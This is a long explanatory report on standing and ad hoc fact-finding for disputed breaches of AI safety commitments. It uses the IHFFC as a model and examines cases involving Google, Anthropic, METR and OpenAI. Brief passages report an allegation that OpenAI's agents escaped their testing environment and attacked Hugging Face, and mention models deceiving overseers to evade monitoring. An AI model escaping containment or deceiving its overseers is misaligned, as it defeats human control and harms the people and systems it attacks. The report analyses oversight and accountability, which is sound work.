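# Standing and ad hoc fact-finding bodies for disputed breaches of AI safety commitments

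## What is a disputed breach of an AI safety commitment, and what would fact-finding settle?

An AI safety commitment is a promise about AI safety made by a company that develops AI, or by a state. It may be voluntary, contractual or required by law. Typically, a developer promises to test each new model for dangerous abilities (such as helping to build biological weapons or break into computer networks), to add safeguards if the tests find such abilities, and to publish the results. A breach is disputed when someone outside the company, such as a regulator, a journalist or a watchdog group, claims that the developer broke its commitment and the developer denies it.

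These disputes are hard to settle because the developer holds most of the evidence, including test scores for unreleased models, logs of what a model did, and the messages in which staff agreed to go ahead with a release. The developer has an interest in the answer, and its critics usually cannot see the evidence. One response is to have a third party establish the facts. An example from international law is the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a permanent body that states accept by a separate declaration under Article 90 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Whether a similar body could work for AI depends first on what kind of questions people would bring to it.

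### Fact-finding and its neighbours

Fact-finding means establishing what happened and why, and setting it out in a report, without ruling on liability or imposing a penalty. After a contested model release, a fact-finder would ask which tests the developer ran and on which version of the model, who saw the results, and which safeguards were running on the day the public got access.

Adjudication applies law to facts and ends in an order that binds the parties. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* begins such a case against OpenAI, over its agents' attack on the AI hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The claims are brought under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment,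 but the Attorney General is a party trying to win the case. The court will make only the findings it needs to decide the legal claims, and it may make none if the parties settle.

An audit checks a company's practice against a standard, usually on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The newest form in AI is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's premises, staff and systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models (the most capable ones at any given time), now has embedded evaluators at Anthropic, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like". An embedded evaluator may well have seen the records central to a later dispute. But its job is to assess risk in general, and it may not have been asked to establish who knew what on a given date.

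Incident reporting, in which the developer itself notifies an authority of an event, is narrower still. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal definitions that trigger this duty and finds them inconsistent. The EU AI Act covers a "serious incident", which mostly means harm that has already occurred. The reporting deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. California's definition also includes some events short of harm, including a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Neither definition covers a developer that misjudged a test result or omitted a promised safeguard if nothing else went wrong. Many disputed breaches would therefore never produce an incident report.

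Reporting matters to fact-finding in one practical way, because investigators can only work with records that still exist. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish an incident's technical context (user interactions, AI agents' actions, changes in their permissions) from its organisational context (documented safeguards, risk assessments, who approved what). An inquiry needs both. Sidhu and colleagues add that current AI agents' memory systems may not be good enough for tracing incidents, which would be a problem for even an independent investigator.

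### When the body exists, and who has to agree

A fact-finding body can be standing, with its members, rules and mandate in place before any incident occurs, or ad hoc, with its members, scope and terms settled after a particular incident. Organisers of an ad hoc inquiry can choose investigators who know the technology in question, but they have to negotiate the terms of reference while logs expire and staff leave. A standing body avoids that negotiation but requires paying people who may have nothing to do for years.

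The other choice is when parties consent to an inquiry. Under case-by-case consent, a party agrees only after an incident and for that incident alone, so it can refuse when it has most to lose. Under advance consent, a party agrees before any incident to be investigated when stated conditions are met. It can do so through a declaration, separate from joining the underlying agreement, that formally accepts an inquiry body's authority. A developer could then sign a safety accord and still decline to be investigated under it. Declarations may also be reciprocal, so that each binds its maker only towards others that have made the same declaration. If two developers sign an accord and only one makes a reciprocal declaration, neither can have the other investigated.

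Compulsory powers give an investigator legal authority to demand documents, testimony and access without the consent of the party under investigation.

A fact-finding body's power need not depend on whether it is permanent. A standing body may still have to ask permission each time it investigates, while a legislature can give an ad hoc inquiry every power it needs. Any of these arrangements also needs a trigger, which is the act that opens an inquiry together with the rule on who may perform it. If only governments can open an inquiry, the body is of little use to a watchdog group with a well-founded complaint.

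### What developers have promised

Today's most important commitments stem from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable without mitigation, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The text did not create a body to check whether they kept these promises.

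The frameworks that followed all rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described these "if-then commitments" as often vague, thinly justified and openly preliminary. He defended them as similar to an early software release, which a company tries out, finds fault with and improves, and argued that critics would do better to watch how often companies revise them than to attack their lack of rigour. This is a reasonable way to develop a risk practice, but it makes a breach harder to establish, because the developer expects to rewrite the commitment against which it would be judged.

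Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023 and has revised many times since. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI has two frameworks: its older Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework that it published in May 2026. According to *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, an article in the Romanian business outlet Capital, the newer framework requires OpenAI to assign each new model a risk level from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

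Two instruments tie such frameworks to law. In Europe, developers can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter commit to writing a safety and security framework, following it and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission has enforcement powers under the Act itself.

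California took a more direct approach with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect at the start of 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, document their mitigations, issue a transparency report before deploying a model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*. They have 15 days to notify the office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Fines run up to $1 million per violation.

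SB 53 also requires a developer to follow the framework it has published, and this duty matters most for disputed breaches. The law leaves the framework's content largely to the developer. A more precise framework makes a breach easier to show, so the statute has the side effect of rewarding vague drafting. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine. A watchdog group that believes it has found a violation can only publish its reasoning.

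In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to tighten SB 53. Its proposal would add explicit duties to monitor models during training and evaluation, which is where the attack began. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a reversal by a company that had opposed the law. Diario TI is more cautious, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom argued against a patchwork of state rules without naming SB 53.

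### Disputes over what happened

A dispute about a breach may concern what happened, whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, or whether a safeguard was as good as the developer had promised. Evidence can settle some of these questions much more easily than others.

Fact-finders are well suited to questions about events, such as whether a company ran a test before or after the release, or whether anyone told the safety team. If they have access and the records survive, they can answer these questions in a way that a reasonable opponent would accept. But a dispute that seems to be only about events can turn out to be about something else, as the one over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

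Google made that model available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It did not publish a card until mid-April. Critics pointed to Google's promises, at the White House in 2023 and again in Seoul, to report publicly on significant new models. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, replied that the March version was an experimental release, that Google had already done safety testing, and that a card would come when the model became generally available. Google said it was honouring its public commitments.

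Everyone agreed on the dates but disputed whether a model that anyone could use counted as released while Google labelled it experimental. An investigator with full access to Google's files could not have settled that question, but could have established whether the dangerous-capability tests were complete by 25 March. This second question was more important, and the public argument hardly touched it. The test results were also significant. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's statement in the model card that the model had passed its "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattack ability.

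Sometimes the parties disagree about which text was in force. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level (ASL-4, a tier of safeguards for more dangerous models) by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current policy contained no such definition. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the detailed warning-sign evaluations in the original promise were still missing. All the documents were public, including a marked-up comparison of the versions, so the remaining dispute was not about facts but about whether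 a company may release itself from a promise by editing it.

### Disputes over thresholds: METR and Anthropic

A threshold dispute is partly about measurement and partly about definition. An outsider with access could settle it quickly if the framework named one test, one passing score and one method of running the test, but frameworks seldom do. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety therefore assumes more than the science can yet support. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. A few weeks later, METR published a case that closely fits her description.

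The threshold in that case concerns automated research and development. Anthropic worries that its AI could help so much with building the next AI that each model arrives sooner than the last, leaving less time to check that it is safe. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point where AI doubles the pace of the company's research, so that twelve months bring as much progress as twenty-four would have before. Anthropic plans to have better protection against theft of its models in place by then, and to monitor all activity within its own AI development, so the crossing date determines when those protections are due.

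In its Risk Report of August 2026, which covered its models as of 15 July, Anthropic said it had not reached the line. In the public version, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The two versions roughly agreed on where the company stood, but the public one sounded more certain that it was below the line.

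METR's examination ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It rested on case-by-case consent, in the sense defined earlier, because Anthropic invited METR and could decline individual requests. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although KSL reports that the companies it works with give it model access and usage credits.

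The main evidence is that the scores of successive Anthropic models began to rise faster. Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into a single index, and METR measured how fast successive models rose on it, including internal models that the public has never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks had become about twice as fast, with a wider plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

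METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration and ruled out faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to make a model. It thought a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Staff who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but that number comes from informal polls and interviews. Compared with a doubling of measured progress, it mostly suggests that people's sense of their own speed can be far from what they produce.

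In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, and it considered that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration under way. Cotra, who had not worked on the investigation, went further after reading her colleagues' findings alongside Anthropic's policy. She said it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, in a comment reproduced in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

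Even with eleven weeks of unusual access, the team reached only a finding of "plausible", partly because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold. The dates also differ. The estimate of a doubling describes October, while the disputed claim concerns models that existed in mid-July, and a rate that is still climbing may have passed two at any point in between.

The remaining questions concern the policy's wording. According to the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information*, Anthropic's policy refers to "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", which could cover a doubling from any cause. If it means a doubling caused by AI, METR's best guesses fall short, because when progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate by a factor of 1.8. But METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025,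 and to the extent that AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers then, the speed-up over a truly unassisted rate must be larger than 1.9. METR also warned that progress on well-specified tasks, which benchmarks can measure, might not represent progress in general. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that Anthropic had recently replaced simpler threshold definitions with more detailed ones. The added detail helps, but some of the choices that decide this case evidently remain open. Even an investigator with perfect access would have to make them, and would then be interpreting the policy rather than finding facts.

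Anthropic did not contest the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though by how much was hard to determine. He promised a further report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its policy, so for now the company itself still judges whether it has crossed its own threshold.

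The redactions make it hard for outsiders to check that judgement. Anthropic had a redaction right, which allows the investigated party to remove non-public information from a report before publication. METR had negotiated permission to disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion to the review, states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. A table lists which important pieces of evidence METR could and could not discuss. The full report had run to about 100 pages, and METR said publicly that readers now had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

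McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was measuring. The second argument is strong in this case, because the evidence of danger is largely the same material that would help developers go faster. It would be much weaker in a dispute over whether someone ran a test on time. Redactions are also not always this restrictive. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that, except where noted in the report, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions.

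Outsiders can compare the public wording of the August report with what METR has disclosed about the private one. They can also plot the scores of released models, though Zvi notes that those scores alone suggest a single jump with one model and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration shows up clearly only when internal models are included, and nobody outside Anthropic can run those. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of whether a bottleneck might soon slow progress are also missing. Outsiders therefore can't test METR's conclusion and can accept it only by trusting METR.

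### Disputes over safeguards: GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can avoid a dispute over whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by assuming that it has. OpenAI did this on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) (a system card is similar to a model card but longer), this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards for High cyber capability as a precaution.

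Once the threshold was settled, the dispute moved to the safeguards. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. The group read the framework as requiring a model rated High in cybersecurity to have safeguards against both misuse by hackers and misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving its overseers. OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards. The company replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model with High cyber capability can also act autonomously over long periods, which it judged this model could not do. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

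Fact-finding could settle part of this dispute. An investigator could establish which protections were running on release day, what OpenAI knew about the model's autonomy, and whether staff had read the clause narrowly before the launch or adopted that reading afterwards. The last point bears on whether OpenAI acted in good faith, and only internal records can show it. A court, or whoever has authority to interpret the framework, would have to decide whether the narrow reading is correct. The same division would arise wherever a developer has promised "adequate" or "appropriate" protection. Investigators could find out how often a safeguard failed under attack, but someone would still have to decide how much failure the promise allowed.

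In September 2026 the Midas Project made a further allegation that depends much more on plain facts. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so. According to Capital, the releases at issue were the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The group found that the system cards for those models included none of the risk levels that the Frontier Governance Framework calls for, which anyone can check by reading the cards.

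OpenAI rejected the allegation. It said it had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it regards as the foundation of its approach, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices line up with regulation. The Midas Project countered that the Preparedness Framework contains no separate assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may have assessed that risk without publishing the result, or it may never have assessed it, which would be much more serious. Published documents cannot show which happened, so someone would have to examine OpenAI's internal records.

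## How does a permanent inquiry commission accepted by separate declaration work, and what has it done?

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission (IHFFC) is a standing body of fifteen experts that has existed since 1991 and has a secretariat in Bern. When one side in a war accuses the other of a serious violation of international humanitarian law, which governs how armies may fight, the Commission can establish what happened. It has completed two investigations, in 2017 and 2024. Neither used the procedure that governments designed for it in the 1970s, which no state has ever started.

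The Commission's legal basis is Article 90 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the protection of war victims under the 1949 Geneva Conventions. During the negotiations, which began in 1974, governments disagreed sharply over the inquiry body. Some wanted every party to submit to inquiries, while others saw this as an intolerable encroachment on their sovereignty (Braverman, 2026, *Fact-Finding in International Law*). They compromised by making acceptance optional, so a state can accept the Commission's authority in advance or decide case by case.

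### The separate declaration

A state accepts the Commission by depositing a declaration with the Swiss government, which keeps the records for Protocol I. The state can do this when it ratifies the Protocol or at any later time. Under Article 90(2)(a), the declaring state recognises the Commission's competence "ipso facto and without special agreement", which amounts to advance consent.

The declaration is also reciprocal. It applies only "in relation to any other High Contracting Party accepting the same obligation". A High Contracting Party is a state that has joined the treaty.

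The Commission could not exist until twenty states had accepted it by declaration. According to the official list, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Etats ayant fait la déclaration prévue à l'article 90* (2025), Sweden made the first declaration on 31 August 1979 and Canada the twentieth on 20 November 1990. The Soviet Union, whose declaration Russia later inherited, was the sixteenth.

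In 2025, the IHFFC told the legal committee of the UN General Assembly that 78 of the Protocol's 175 parties had made the declaration. The number has almost stopped growing. Andorra and Honduras made declarations in mid-2025, the first since Palestine's in March 2018, and Russia withdrew its declaration between those dates. The United Kingdom is now the only permanent member of the UN Security Council with a declaration in force.

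Declaring states elect the fifteen members for five-year terms, and each state may nominate one candidate. Members must be people of high moral standing and established impartiality, and they do not represent their governments, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) factsheet *The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2021). The electing states must also ensure fair representation of the world's regions, but after the 1996 election the Commission had eleven Europeans and nobody from Asia, as its then president, Frits Kalshoven, reported in *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*.

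Interest in the elections has been moderate. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) reports that 58 of the 76 states then entitled to vote took part in the 2021 election. Switzerland scheduled the next election for 20 November 2026, and the new members' terms are due to begin in spring 2027.

### How much the declarations cover

The declarations are reciprocal, so an inquiry can proceed without further consent only if both sides of a war have made one. The Commission's reach is therefore better measured by the number of pairs of states that have both declared than by the number of declaring states.

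Suppose that a treaty has n parties and that k of them have declared. The parties form n(n−1)/2 different pairs, and in k(k−1)/2 of these both states have declared. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share of pairs that the declarations cover:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{k(k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

In July 2024, 76 of 174 parties had declared, so 5,700 of 30,102 possible pairs (18.9%) could use the procedure without asking anyone's permission. Now 78 of 175 parties (45%) have declared, and coverage is 6,006 of 30,450 pairs, or 19.7%. Coverage is roughly the square of the share of parties that have declared, so it stays low until most of them have. To cover half of all pairs, the Commission would need 124 declarations, 46 more than it has.

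Only one state has declared in 49.7% of pairs (the mixed case), and neither has in the remaining 30.6%. A state that declares today gains a right to inquiries against the 78 states that have already declared, but not against the other 96 parties.

The formula wrongly treats every pair as equally likely to fight. It also leaves out states that never joined the Protocol, such as Israel. Many states involved in recent wars, including Syria, Yemen, Ethiopia, Armenia and Azerbaijan, are missing from the Swiss list, so the Commission's practical coverage is probably lower than the formula suggests.

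### When one side has made no declaration

Article 90(2)(d) applies when not all parties to a conflict have made the declaration. A party may still request an inquiry, but the Commission must pass the allegation to the accused state and ask for its consent. The Commission cannot proceed without that consent, which covers only the conflict in question.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state that has not made a declaration can request an inquiry into one that has. Braverman argues that the Commission would not need the accused state's specific consent, presumably because that state consented when it made its declaration. This is hard to reconcile with the treaty text, under which a declaration applies only towards states "accepting the same obligation". A state that accepts the Commission for one war has not accepted the same obligation as a state that accepts it for all future wars. The Swiss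 Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2026) takes the stricter view that a state can accept the Commission for a single conflict only if the other parties also consent. On that reading, the accused state would have to consent to the inquiry even though it has made a declaration.

### What the Commission may investigate, and who can ask

The Commission may inquire only into facts alleged to be a "grave breach" (the treaties' term for the worst offences) or another serious violation of the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol. The ICRC describes it as an investigative body that does not issue judgments or address questions of law.

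The Commission can hardly avoid forming a view of the law, although it has no power to make that view binding. It cannot decide whether an allegation is serious enough to investigate without some view of what the law prohibits. According to the ICRC's factsheet, the Commission also has the task of investigating whether a serious violation "has in fact occurred", which is a question of law as well as fact.

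Protocol I applies only to wars between states. In 1996 the Commission announced that it was also willing to investigate civil wars if the parties consented. Kalshoven wrote a few years later that no government had objected. But Charles Garraway, a former member of the Commission, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission and Gaza* (2024) that the extension was controversial and that some states did not accept it, including some that had accepted the Commission's competence by declaration.

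Only a state can trigger an inquiry. An earlier edition of the ICRC's factsheet, *The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2001), states explicitly that private individuals, organisations and the Commission itself cannot. The Commission may write to governments to offer its services, but an offer has no legal effect unless they accept it.

Any declaring state may request an inquiry into a war between other states, provided that all the parties to that war have declared. With 78 declarations, 76 outside governments could open an inquiry into a war between two declaring states without permission from either. This could matter a great deal if neither belligerent wanted an inquiry.

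The Commission's one other task under Article 90 is to restore "an attitude of respect" for the Conventions and the Protocol through its "good offices", a diplomatic term for the help that a neutral outsider offers to the parties in a dispute. Both investigations that the Commission has completed were based on its good offices rather than the inquiry procedure.

### How an inquiry would run

Unless the parties agree otherwise, a chamber of seven people conducts the inquiry. Five are members of the Commission, and each side in the conflict names one of the other two. None of the seven may be a national of a party to the conflict. If a side fails to name its member in time, Article 90(3)(b) requires the Commission's president to fill the seat from the Commission, so a side can't stop the inquiry by refusing to name someone.

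The chamber invites the parties to help it and present evidence. It may also look for other evidence, including at the scene. It must then disclose all the evidence to the parties, who may comment on it and challenge it. According to the ICRC's factsheet, the evidence is also disclosed to any other states concerned, which may comment on it.

These rules protect an accused state from a finding based on evidence it has never seen. They may also discourage cooperation during a war, because an army that hands over its targeting records to clear its name also gives them to its enemy.

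A state that makes a declaration consents to the opening of an inquiry. Article 90 gives the chamber no compulsory powers, so the state can still decide how much to reveal during it.

When the chamber has finished, the Commission sends the parties a report with its findings and any recommendations. Under Article 90(5)(c), it may publish the findings only if all the parties to the conflict ask it to. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law adds an exception for cases where the state under investigation has done nothing to end the violations, but the treaty provision doesn't contain one.

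This right is far stronger than the one Anthropic had over METR's report. Anthropic could remove evidence from a report that was still published, whereas Article 90 lets a single party keep the whole report from the public. Garraway attributes the rule to the Commission's original purpose, which was to calm a conflict rather than hold anyone publicly to account.

Declaring states and voluntary donors pay the Commission's administrative costs. The state that requests an inquiry must advance the full cost of the chamber, and the accused state reimburses up to half of it. The parties can agree on other arrangements, but if they don't, a government outside the conflict that requested an inquiry in the general interest would pay at least half the cost.

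### The years without a case, and Kunduz

The Commission had no case for more than twenty-five years after its creation in 1991. Accounts that call it entirely unused date from before May 2017. Kalshoven called it "largely unused" while he was its president, and thought the need for consent might be one reason. It did approach governments during this period. Garraway writes that it at first kept these approaches confidential, which made it look moribund, and that it now publishes its offers on its website.

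The best-known request to the Commission came from Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, after US forces attacked its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015. A charity cannot trigger an inquiry, so the Commission wrote to the American and Afghan governments, offering to investigate independently and noting that it needed consent. According to The Practical Guide, the United States declined the offer. It acknowledged responsibility for the attack and relied on an investigation by its own military, part of which it later declassified.

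The ordinary procedure would not have helped MSF even if it had been a state. Neither the United States nor Afghanistan had made a declaration, so both could refuse. They were also fighting on the same side against an insurgency, and Article 90 was written for wars between states. The Commission could have acted only under its own offer to investigate other conflicts with the parties' consent. That left an investigation by the armed force that had carried out the attack.

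The Commission has since made many other offers. The table lists the main ones from The Practical Guide and Braverman's article. Its third column uses the Swiss list of declarations to show whether the governments concerned had accepted the Commission in advance.

| Offer | Governments approached | Declaration in force? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | United States, Afghanistan | Neither | United States declined |
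| Schools and hospitals in northern Syria, 2016 | Syria | No | Syria did not accept |
| Kerch Strait, December 2018 | Russia, Ukraine | Both | Both refused |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, October 2020 | Armenia, Azerbaijan | Neither | No reply on record |
| Tigray, December 2020 | Ethiopia | No | No reply on record |
| Yemen, June 2021 | Yemen | No | No reply on record |
| War in Ukraine, March 2022 | Russia, Ukraine | Ukraine only | No reply on record |
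| War in Gaza, November 2023 | Israel, Palestine | Palestine only | No inquiry |
| World Central Kitchen convoy in Gaza, April 2024 | Governments including Australia, Canada, Palestine, Poland, United Kingdom, United States | All named except United States | Poland accepted |

The Kerch Strait offer followed a clash on 25 November 2018 in which Russian forces seized three Ukrainian naval vessels. Both states had declarations in force, so they had already consented. The Commission needed only a request from Russia, Ukraine or any of the 75 other states that had then made declarations, but none made one. According to the Swiss dates, Russia and Ukraine both had declarations in force from the start of their conflict in 2014 until October 2019, although Garraway writes that no conflict between two declaring states arose in the period when the Commission lay idle.

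### Eastern Ukraine, 2017

The Commission's only published findings also come from that conflict. On 23 April 2017 an explosion hit a patrol vehicle near Pryshyb, in a part of Luhansk province that armed groups controlled. It killed a paramedic and injured two monitors, all from the Special Monitoring Mission of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states including Russia and Ukraine. The OSCE needed to know whether someone had deliberately attacked its staff, so in May its secretary general, Lamberto Zannier, asked the Commission to lead an investigation.

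The OSCE could not request an ordinary inquiry because it is neither a state nor a party to the conflict. Instead, the OSCE and the Commission signed a memorandum of understanding, and the Commission classified the work as good offices. According to Braverman, it did so because an ordinary inquiry would have required Russia's consent, and Russia did not recognise the Commission's competence. However, she dates Russia's withdrawal to 2019 in a footnote, and the Swiss list confirms that Russia's declaration was in force in April 2017. Russia and Ukraine had therefore both formally consented in advance, but no state was willing to start the procedure.

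Russia denied that it was a party to the fighting in eastern Ukraine, so it could still have contested an ordinary inquiry by arguing that this was not a war between two declaring states. A state that has made a declaration can no longer refuse consent, but it can dispute whether the conditions for an inquiry exist.

Because the investigators worked by agreement, the rules on chambers also did not apply to them. Alfredo Labbé, a Chilean ambassador and a vice-president of the Commission, led the team. He chose the other members from the Commission's proposals, in consultation with Zannier. Neither side in the conflict named any members. The Commission assembled and deployed the group, which worked under the name Independent Forensic Investigation team rather than the Commission's own.

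The team examined the damaged vehicle, the site and material collected there. It also reviewed documents, interviewed witnesses and had the injuries forensically analysed. It concluded that the most likely cause was a TM-62M, a Russian-made anti-tank mine, which someone had probably laid a day or two earlier.

The patrol was probably not the target, because the monitors seldom used that road, had decided to take it at the last minute, and anyone wanting to lay a mine while they were on their way would have had little opportunity. But people in the area knew that civilians often used the road. The team concluded that any recent laying of anti-vehicle mines there violated humanitarian law, because the mines would predictably strike people indiscriminately.

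The mandate excluded criminal responsibility and accountability for the explosion, so the report could answer the question that mattered most to the OSCE without accusing anyone by name. It still reached a legal conclusion, which a body strictly limited to finding facts would have left to others.

The OSCE's Permanent Council, its regular decision-making body, received the report on 7 September 2017, about four and a half months after the explosion. Because the OSCE had commissioned the work, it could decide what to publish, and released an executive summary. Under the ordinary rules, publication would have required requests from both Russia and Ukraine. The full report remains confidential, and Braverman was refused access to it for her research.

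She compares the investigation with a report by UN human rights monitors that covered three months of events in Ukraine and, in a sentence or two, attributed the same explosion to a landmine. The forensic team's account is much more exact, as expected from a group with only one incident to explain. This shows the value of a narrow mandate more than that of a permanent commission. The OSCE and the Commission agreed on the terms and chose the team only after the explosion, much as the organisers of an ad hoc inquiry would have done. The permanent body contributed experts, an established name and a point of contact.

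Braverman also credits the investigation with easing tensions and making room for the parties to talk privately about mines. She may be right, but this is an inference, because she worked from the executive summary and cites no one who took part in such talks. In December 2018, little more than a year after the report, Russia and Ukraine both refused the Commission's help over the Kerch Strait.

### Is good offices a legitimate route?

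The wording of Article 90 gives the Commission a reasonable basis for using good offices to investigate facts. The provisions on declarations and consent refer to the competence to "enquire", while the good offices provision gives the Commission the task to "facilitate" respect for the law. Braverman infers from this difference that the consent requirements apply only to inquiries. Kalshoven described inquiry and good offices as independent tasks long before the OSCE made its request.

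There are good arguments on the other side. Rule 28 of the Commission's own rules treats good offices as something to consider after an inquiry. Françoise Krill, a legal adviser at the ICRC, wrote in 1991 that the Commission could not restore respect for the law without assessing the facts in legal terms. If she was right, good offices would be hard to separate from an inquiry. The negotiating history also supports this view, because governments that fought to keep a veto over inquiries are very unlikely to have agreed to a second procedure that established the same facts without a veto.

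States have nevertheless shown little sign of objecting. Since 2004 the General Assembly's regular resolution on the Protocols has mentioned the two tasks in separate paragraphs, and from 2018 it noted the mission in Ukraine with approval. Braverman takes this as implicit endorsement. The route is also less intrusive than it may look, because it gives the Commission no power over anyone who has not agreed to cooperate, so it cannot give investigators access to an unwilling state's files.

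### Russia's withdrawal

Russia withdrew its declaration in October 2019 but remained a party to Protocol I. President Putin signed the order on 16 October, and the Swiss government received the notice on 23 October, which it records as the withdrawal date. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2019) informed the other parties a week later.

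Russia's stated reasons for withdrawing its declaration were mostly about the Commission's inactivity. The Russian Foreign Ministry complained in its *Press release on the withdrawal of the declaration* (2019) that the Commission had not functioned effectively in almost thirty years and that most parties to the Protocol had never recognised it. The law that Putin signed on 12 November, quoted in UNIAN's *Kremlin publishes law revoking Protocol Additional to 1949 Geneva Conventions*, added that Russia was paying annual contributions without having a member on the Commission, and that others might abuse the Commission's powers.

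The ministry was right that the ordinary procedure had never operated, though it did not mention the investigation in Luhansk two years before. But Russia had helped cause the inactivity it complained about by refusing the Commission's offer ten months earlier. The fear of abuse is also hard to reconcile with the fact that the Commission cannot compel evidence or publish findings without the parties' agreement.

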